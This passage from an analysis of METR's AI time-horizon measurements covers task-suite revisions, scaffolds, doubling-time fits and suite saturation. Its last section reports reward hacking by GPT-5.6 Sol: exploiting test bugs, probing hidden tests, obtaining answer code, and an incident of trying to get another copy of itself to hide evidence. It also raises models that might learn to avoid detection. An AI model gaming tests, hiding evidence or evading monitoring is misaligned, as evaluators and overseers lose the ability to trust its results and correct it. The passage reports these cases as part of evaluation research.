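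| Task | What it asks for | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (RE-Bench) | Train GPT-2 to be a good chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Rust contest (RE-Bench) | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling law (RE-Bench) | Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding (RE-Bench) | Repair a language model whose word representations someone has scrambled | 50% | 100% |
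| Symbolic regression (HCAST) | Guess a hidden function when each test of it is costly | 0% | 83% |

The average success rate on the four RE-Bench tasks rose from 25% to more than 96%. Judging by METR's labels, each task seems to be its own family, which would give it full weight. All four are eight-hour tasks, so they are close to the model's horizon, where a few results can change the curve most.

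Training on the public tasks would produce this pattern, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any public task in the suite. METR also noted that the model did unusually well in Anthropic's own tests on other tasks where the goal is to improve a number as far as possible. METR concluded that the high scores are probably real.

That is a reasonable conclusion, but it leaves open which figure to use. For a reader interested in optimizing machine-learning code, it makes sense to include the RE-Bench results. For software work in general, five such problems among the 31 longest tasks may give that specialty too much weight, and 7 hours may be closer to the truth than 12. When METR also corrected the private-task figure for noise in the human times, it got between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve, which is at the bottom of the published interval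 of 5 to 66 hours.

The test is also a limited answer to Goel. It can detect training on METR's public tasks, but a company that trained on thousands of similar exercises would raise its scores on the private tasks as well.

### What changed in January 2026

In principle, a time horizon should change less than a benchmark score when the task suite changes. If METR added 20 very hard tasks, every model's average score would drop, but the horizons should stay about the same if those tasks were also very long. In January 2026, METR replaced enough of its tasks to show how far this is true in practice.

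METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST and were left out of the original paper, but later passed METR's quality checks. Most of the tasks METR removed or changed had confusing descriptions, mistakes in the scoring program or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both.

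METR carried only 102 of the original 170 tasks into TH1.1 unchanged. If it did not change the SWAA questions, only 36 of the 102 take a minute or longer. For models that pass nearly every SWAA question, TH1.1 is therefore closer to a new suite than one would expect from the 155 retained tasks.

METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer, one fewer than in TH1. The suite also has exactly five RE-Bench tasks. If those are the five with human times, METR has not successfully timed anyone on any of its long HCAST tasks.

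METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Going by the models it fitted on TH1.1 in March, less those it added after January, the 14 were:

- from OpenAI, two early versions of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3 and GPT-5;
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

METR gave several reasons for leaving out the others. Some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not built to use tools, so they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others were so far behind the best models when they came out that they were unlikely to affect the trend. Two of the 14, o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, were nearly left out too, but METR ran them on the new tasks in its old software before OpenAI withdrew them.

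METR published both figures for these seven models. All of them predate the regularization correction of March 2026.

| Model | TH1 horizon (95% interval), minutes | TH1.1 horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | +29% |
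| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | +11% |

The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell and those of the five newer models rose, which also makes the trend since 2023 steeper. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50% longer than the March version's on the old suite, but the two are level on the new one. The order of o3 and Claude Opus 4 did not change, but GPT-5's lead over o3 grew from 44 minutes to 93.

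METR attributes the slight difference in difficulty between its old and new tasks to having no rigid rule for selecting them, and says the revision showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours, so GPT-4's could have fallen and GPT-5's risen because the short tasks became harder for their recorded length and the long ones easier. Long tasks would seem easier if METR had overestimated how long they take people, which is hard to rule out because so few of them have been timed with people.

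### New tasks or new software

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, so the table mixes the two effects. To separate them, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. It then ran three of those models on the new tasks in both.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
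| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 | not run | 320 |

The last figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is METR's published TH1.1 horizon. The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect shortened it by 17% on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones, so most of o3's rise came from the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed with either the new tasks or the new software.

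GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. Its horizon fell by about a third when METR changed only the software or only the tasks, and by a little under half when METR changed both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34% when METR changed only the software, but the intervals are very wide and METR found no significant difference in the model's task-by-task scores.

METR attributes most of the January changes to the tasks and to random noise between runs, and relatively little to the software. The figures support this on average. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce across a suite of this size. For a single model, however, the software could shift a horizon on the old tasks by about a third in either direction. GPT-5 was in neither comparison, so its 55% rise cannot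 be divided between the tasks and the software.

METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria and concluded that both models were somewhat sensitive to their scaffold, including the wording of their prompts.

### Running an evaluation

According to METR's time-horizon page, staff must set up access to a model and learn how it behaves before they can try it on the development set. For an unreleased model, this includes security controls. For an open model, they must find a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because stored copies of METR's private tasks could leak.

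The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people review the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. For the original paper, generating the models' output for the runs and preliminary experiments used roughly 50,000 hours of computing on H100s (Nvidia's high-end AI chips) or the equivalent.

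Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a basic scaffold called Modular. The model proposes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of its allowance. METR gave the agents no instructions tailored to particular tasks. GPT-2 could read too little text at once to use a scaffold, so METR assumed it would fail every HCAST and RE-Bench task. This assumption seems safe, since the far stronger GPT-3 failed them all.

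OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in Modular, so METR built more elaborate scaffolds for them. In Triframe, which it used for o1, each step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands based on the plan and three that ignore it, for variety.
3. It scores all six commands twice, from −2 to 2.
4. The scaffold executes the command with the highest average score.

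METR now mainly uses Triframe and ReAct, a simple loop much like Modular. Critics argue that this understates what the models can do, because programmers use them in coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* claims that much of the recent change in real-world capability came from these products rather than from better models. It also claims that METR tests models only in Inspect, a proprietary harness that is almost certainly worse.

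Parts of this are mistaken. Inspect is an open-source framework in which METR can run different scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. A reply from METR's side to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* pointed out that METR had tested both, as well as other scaffolds before them. It tried Claude Code with two earlier Claude models in 2025, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvements.

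In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a new comparison on TH1.1. It measured the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with those it had already measured in ReAct and Triframe. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, while GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second is weak evidence that Triframe suited GPT-5 better.

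METR checked whether the commercial products had been at a disadvantage. It read the runs in which they did much worse than its own scaffolds and found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so it re-scored these runs. It also suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens, since the model was still completing tasks as it approached its limit of 8 million. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the horizon in a preliminary measurement.

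The transcripts show a mismatch between the products and the test. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that limited the number of queries, it repeatedly used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results.

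Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check on the agent and correct it as it works, while the agents in METR's tests work alone. The products could therefore help programmers a lot without changing a model's time horizon, so METR's result doesn't refute the claim that they changed how much people get done. The result also applies to only one pair of models. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might be much better at using Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. METR also thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make the agents moderately better.

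## The doubling time and what it depends on

METR turns its horizons into a rate of progress by fitting a straight line. It takes the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon, h, and relates it to the model's release date, the day the developer first announced the model:

log h = a + g × date

Here a sets the height of the line and g is its slope, the amount log h rises per day. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which picks the a and g that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. When a horizon doubles, its natural logarithm rises by 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g days. The 207-day doubling time in the 2025 paper corresponds to a slope of about 0.00335 per day, or horizons that grow 3.4-fold each year.

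The line is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, so only the proportional size of an error matters. Recording GPT-2's horizon as two seconds instead of four distorts the fit as much as recording a later model's as five hours instead of ten.

### Doubling times from two models

Two models are enough to estimate a rough doubling time. On TH1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon grew 91-fold in 986 days, which is about 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. The period can be split at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025.

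| From | To | Doublings | Days | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.1 | 713 | 174 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 273 | 113 |
| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 986 | 151 |

An error in one model's time horizon changes the estimated doubling time more when the period is shorter. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Those two values give doubling times of 182 and 76 days for the period since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 176 and 128 days for the longer period since GPT-4.

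Lee noted that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Taken at face value, that is a doubling time of two months. But because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

A regression uses every model on the line, so no single model has this much influence, though those at either end of the period still have the most.

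### Where the line starts

METR has published doubling times for several starting years and for both of its earlier task suites. The last row shows the figure that Faisal, citing The Information, reports for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Models on the line | Suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 | TH1 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
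| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.1, with the three oldest models from TH1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
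| November 2026 update | TH2 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The doubling time depends more on the trend line's starting year than on the task suite. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 shortens it by about a fifth at most, while moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts it by nearly half on TH1 and by more than half on TH1.1. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without its starting year. Newsroom America, for example, writes that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is closer to the estimates from later trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024.

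The task suite has no effect on the doubling time over the full series because the series covers about 13 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, and METR's January 2026 changes moved most horizons by less than one doubling. The changes matter more for the period since 2023, because horizons fell for the GPT-4 versions near the start and rose for the newest models. The new doubling time for that period, 131 days, is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance. The interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

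Trend lines that start in 2024 are steep partly because they leave out most of a flat period and keep all of the rise that followed. On TH1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o still had one of only about 5 minutes in May 2024. Over the next 18 months, horizons grew 64-fold, doubling every 93 days. Starting the line in 2024 would be right if something lasting changed that year, but misleading if the rise was partly a catch-up.

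The doubling time of 110 days reported in November 2026 does not show that progress has slowed since January, when METR reported 89 days. The two estimates use different task suites and models, and their trend lines may not start in the same year. The January figure also predates the correction of the regularization mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about 0.3 of a doubling. Horizons have doubled roughly eight times since the start of 2024, so the correction would add only a few days to the doubling time.

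### Testing for a break in 2024

Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a model on the trend would rarely land so far from it by chance. The result held when they changed the method, for example by using graded scores. They took it as a sign that the trend might have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. But the test covers only one model, and an unusually good model could produce this result without any change in the slope.

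A direct test would add a bend to the line:

log h = a + g × date + c × (days since the break)

The last term is zero for models released before the break, so c measures how much faster log h rises after it. If c is clearly above zero, growth sped up.

Choosing the date of the bend is difficult. Testing for a bend in 2024 because the chart seems to show one there makes it too easy to find one that isn't real. A fair test would try every plausible date, keep the strongest bend, and compare it with the strongest bend found the same way in data simulated without one. It would also refit the bent line on each bootstrap sample, because the models are tested on the same tasks and their errors are therefore correlated.

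Even then, Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they reported low confidence in the trend for those years. The best evidence is how well a trend line predicts models released after it was drawn, and some results can now be compared with the March 2025 line.

### Which models count

METR fits the trend line only to models that set a new record, which were 17 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1 and 11 of 14 on TH1.1. This keeps a small, cheap model released in 2025 from dragging down a line meant to track the frontier. But if two models are equally good and METR overestimates one of them, that one is more likely to set the record. METR measured far more models in 2025 than there were to measure in 2020, so this effect has probably grown, which would make the trend look slightly too steep. Errors that models share because they attempt the same tasks don't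 contribute to this effect.

Missing models have the opposite effect. METR doesn't test every release. If it doesn't test a model that would have set a record, the line reaches that model's horizon only when METR tests a later model.

Developers also have stronger models than they have released, and including these can change the measured pace of progress. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, measured this pace with an index of benchmark scores rather than time horizons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public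 models alone, one could still make a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Starting the horizon line in 2024 raises the same problem.

The three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have horizon estimates only from TH1, so METR's full TH1.1 trend combines results from two task suites. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR wanted to test them, so METR ran the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well, and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

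These early points strongly influence the trend because they are so far from the rest. If GPT-2's true horizon were four seconds instead of two, there would be 12 doublings between it and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 13, and a doubling time calculated from the two would be about 8% longer. To check how much the trend depended on one-second questions, Kwa and colleagues removed the SWAA tasks and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period, which they considered consistent with the long-run trend. Faster growth is also what one would expect if progress had already begun to speed up.

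### The shape of the curve

A straight line on a logarithmic chart represents exponential growth. METR also tried fitting a linear trend, in which horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbolic one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. METR found that the exponential trend fitted models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than either alternative.

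A rough version of the comparison takes only three models. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019 and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. GPT-3.5, dated March 2022, is almost exactly halfway between them, and METR put its horizon at about 30 seconds. The simplest curve of each type through the two end points gives these values for March 2022:

| Curve | Predicted horizon | Compared with GPT-3.5's 30 seconds |
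|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 minutes | 110 times too long |
| Exponential | 2 minutes | 4 times too long |
| Hyperbolic | 4 seconds | 7 or 8 times too short |

The linear curve fails badly. The hyperbolic curve does only somewhat worse than the exponential here, but to pass through both end points it has to become infinite within a day of o3's release, which did not happen. This example exaggerates the hyperbola's problems, because one that METR fits to all the models doesn't have to pass through either point exactly.

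METR does not use a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It is also hard to tell from early data where such a curve will level off. If horizons could never exceed 100 hours, then by the time they reached five hours, the ceiling would have lowered them by only about 5% compared with pure exponential growth. METR's estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, so this effect would be too small to detect. This is a good argument against fitting a logistic curve, but it also means that a good exponential fit cannot rule out a ceiling.

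It also cannot rule out gradual acceleration. Suppose the next doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 1,100 days, or about three years. But after one year it would be only 1.4 times as long as under steady 110-day doublings, which is again within METR's usual error. METR's published comparison of curves also stops in March 2025, before most of the fast growth. Outside reanalyses have found that several trajectories fit the data.

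The idea of an infinite horizon comes from Kwa and colleagues. If an artificial general intelligence could complete every task that human experts can, however long, with at least a 50% success rate, its 50% horizon would be infinite by definition. For the horizon to go from finite to infinite by the time that system is released, the trend would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

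This argument assumes that such a system will exist and doesn't help predict when. An infinite horizon also doesn't imply unlimited ability or even reliability. A system that completed 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon and no 80% horizon.

### Why the slope matters more than the level

Errors in the level of the horizons affect forecasts much less than errors in the slope. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this using o1's horizon of 39 minutes and the past doubling time of 218 days. A working month of 167 hours is about 257 times as long as o1's horizon, or eight doublings.

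| Horizon of o1 | Doubling time | Doublings to one month | Time after o1's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 minutes | 218 days | 8 | 4.8 years |
| 19.5 minutes | 218 days | 9 | 5.4 years |
| 39 minutes | 436 days | 8 | 9.6 years |
| 39 minutes | 109 days | 8 | 2.4 years |

Halving the horizon adds one doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8 years, because it slows down all eight doublings.

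The faster horizons double, the less the disputes about human times matter for forecasting. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code. If every horizon were too long by that factor, AI would reach any given horizon 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later than the chart suggests, a delay of 8 to 15 months at 110 days per doubling.

Errors in the human times leave the doubling time unchanged only if they are the same at every task length. ErnestScribbler tested several versions of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of them. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings each milestone forward by five to nine weeks at a 110-day doubling time. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, because METR's public data was insufficient. If they did, METR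 has underestimated the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### The forecast of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to forecast when a model would reach a one-month horizon. They chose a month partly because of Ngo's essay and partly because new employees often begin to produce value after about that long. An AI that could handle a month-long task might likewise be able to learn the context of a workplace.

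To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, METR made 10,000 random changes to the data for each of several sources of error, including the choice of tasks, models and runs, the noise in human times, and its own settings for weighting and regularization. Its central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. The paper gives the end of the range as mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. Assuming the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, METR put about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

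Working back from mid-2029 at one doubling every 207 days gives the horizon that the long-run trend implied for each later model. The horizons used here for Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 are the January 2026 values.

| Model | Released | Long-run trend | METR's estimate | Estimate ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.6 |
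| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 12 hours | 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.3 hours | about 39 hours | 7 |

The last column has grown from 2 to 7, as it would if the doubling time had shortened. If the long-run trend had the right slope and only the wrong level, the column would have stayed roughly constant. Claude Opus 4.6 alone would not settle this, because the lowest corrected values for its horizon are a little over five hours, about twice what the trend implied, and o3's horizon was also about twice the trend. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, because METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, when the long-run trend implied about three. Astra's value also suggests a shorter doubling time, but it comes from a new suite in which most task lengths are estimates.

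METR's own staff have also been surprised. In early 2026, Cotra expected AI agents to still fail about half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, but within weeks she no longer found this plausible. METR's data included 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

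No model on METR's chart has yet reached a one-month horizon. Astra's horizon of 39 hours is about 2.1 doublings short of it. If horizons double every 110 days, a model released around April 2027 would reach one month. At the old rate of 207 days, that would happen around November 2027. If Astra's true horizon is half of METR's estimate, the earlier date moves to about August 2027. All of these dates are well before mid-2029 and match the faster of the paper's two forecasts.

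These dates assume that the slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues said that most of their uncertainty came from changes in the trend and doubts about whether it applies to real work, neither of which their simulations included. They expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat. Developers had increased the computing used to train leading models at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 and might not be able to continue at that rate, although better algorithms could make up part of the difference. Training models to act as agents, by rewarding them for successful outcomes, could speed up the trend or turn out to have been a one-time gain.

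They also predicted that AI would do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to one month. Astra has reached that range. In its Anthropic study, METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Doubling times on METR's own tasks have not shown further acceleration so far, since the 110 days reported in November 2026 are almost the same as the 109 METR calculated on TH1 for 2024 and 2025.

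## The ceiling of the suite, cheating and the longer tasks of November 2026

The case for a faster trend depends largely on the strongest models of 2026, which METR has had the most trouble measuring. By May 2026, those models passed so many of the long tasks in TH1.1 that METR stopped vouching for horizons above 16 hours. In June, it reported on a model that cheated so often that its horizon came out at 11 hours or at more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. In November, METR added much longer tasks.

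### When the hard tasks run out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. The passes put a lower bound on the horizon and the failures put an upper bound on it, which Lee describes as bracketing the model's capabilities. A suite is saturated when it has too few tasks that the best models fail.

Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or more. Cotra counted software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved most of them at least some of the time.

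With so few failures, METR's estimate depends mainly on how steeply the fitted curve falls. The table shows three curves for an imaginary model. All three give it an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, but their different slopes lead to very different 50% horizons.

| Task length | Slope 0.8, horizon 8.5 hours | Slope 0.6, horizon 15 hours | Slope 0.4, horizon 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 92% | 89% |
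| 1.5 hours | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 69% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 38% | 49% | 61% |
| 100 hours | 12% | 24% | 43% |

On tasks of up to four hours, which make up most of the suite, the predictions differ by at most eight percentage points. On 16-hour tasks they differ by up to 23 points, but METR has only five tasks of that length or longer. A model with the steepest curve should pass about two of these, and one with the flattest about three. A difference of about one passed task therefore separates a horizon of one working day from a horizon of six.

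Luck could easily account for a difference of one task. If the model always passes or always fails any given task, and each of the five has a 38% chance of being one it passes, it will pass three or more of them over a quarter of the time. If the chance is 61%, it will pass two or fewer about 30% of the time.

Ranking two strong models is just as difficult. With a slope of 0.6, a model whose horizon is twice as long as another's is at most about 10 percentage points more likely to pass any given task. Over five tasks, it would pass at most about half a task more on average. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that the suite made it very hard to tell levels of capability apart in this range.

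If a model passed every task, its estimated horizon would be infinite, because a longer horizon would always fit the results better than a shorter one. If it passed 90% of tasks at every length, the best-fitting curve would be a flat line that never crossed 50%, so the method would give no estimate. A real model near the ceiling fails some long tasks, which keeps the estimate finite, but each of those failures has a large effect on the result.

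METR could avoid some of this by giving every model the same slope, the method that best predicted unseen results in its March 2026 tests. The horizon would then depend less on a few long tasks. But METR would be assuming that the newest model's success rate falls with task length as quickly as older models' rates do, and it has little data on long tasks to check that.

### The notice of May 2026

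METR reached the ceiling of the suite three weeks after releasing TH1.1, when it added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February 2026. Lee quotes a warning about the result from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

On 8 May, 99 days after releasing the suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

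METR could therefore say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and a minimum is hard to use in a trend line. Plotting Mythos at exactly 16 hours would probably understate recent growth. If METR instead plotted the value at which the curve crossed 50%, the doubling time would depend partly on the curve's assumed shape.

METR's policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It published horizons for seven models on the new suite between early February and mid-April. As of the start of September, its update log had no entries after Mythos. METR gives limited staff time as one reason for such gaps, so saturation may not fully explain this one. But saturation tends to keep the newest and strongest models, the ones readers most want to see, off the chart.

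Evidence from outside the suite suggests that some models could already do much longer work. Cotra cites AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a giant game to another platform, all projects that would take people weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but better than a naive reading of their horizons would imply.

These demonstrations can't replace a horizon, though. Cotra describes them as very well specified, so they are among the long jobs that suit agents best. People also tend to hear about the attempts that worked, while METR chooses its tasks beforehand and counts every failure. One successful compiler shows that a model can do a months-long task, but not how often it would succeed at other tasks of that length.

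### How METR treats cheating

When a model's horizon depends on a few long tasks, it matters a great deal whether the model passed them without cheating. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR elsewhere calls this behavior reward hacking.

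METR's reviewers check for cheating after the runs finish, and their standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. This rule had little effect on the chart when cheating was rare.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in ReAct, its simple scaffold. In one case the model used its submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon on TH1.1 in three ways.

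| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. That is almost a year and a half of progress at 110 days per doubling. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the standard rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while counting the cheating as success gives a time horizon of nearly seven full-time work weeks.

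The differences come from how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. Without cheating, it passes four and fails two, and it cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 80% if the cheating counts as success.

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model would have failed them all without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed them all. Leaving them out assumes it would have passed them about as often as similar tasks on which it didn't cheat.

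Which assumption is closest depends on why the model cheats. If it cheats only when it is stuck, the standard rule is about right. If it takes a shortcut whenever it finds one, the standard rule is too harsh, because the model could have solved some of those tasks properly. Closing the loophole and rerunning the same tasks would test this directly.

Leaving the runs out produced the least useful estimate, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon. The upper bound of 11,400 hours is more than five and a half years of full-time work and almost 900 times the lower bound. Counting the runs as successes has a similar problem, since it gives a horizon at least nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

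The standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures gives the most plausible number, but the true horizon could be lower. If the model also cheated on short tasks, applying the rule to those runs would flatten its curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon of a strong model. Any cheating that the reviewers missed would also raise the estimate, because METR would have recorded it as success.

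The rule may have mattered for an earlier model too. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article by Smith that its publisher labels as AI-generated, puts GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's horizon by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

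METR warns that the amount of cheating depends on the model but may also depend on the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the task instructions. The same model's horizon could therefore change if METR stated a rule more clearly.

### Judging a model without a reliable horizon

METR did not consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but it still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible, and did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models.

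METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are useful evidence, though OpenAI made the model METR was judging. The trend is weaker evidence here. It is a sensible starting guess because most models fall close to it, but a safety evaluation most needs to catch a model that jumps well above it.

The terms of the evaluation matter more when so much depends on METR's judgment. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that these teams were checking for confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

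METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly. OpenAI had noticed and reported undesirable behavior when using the model itself, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

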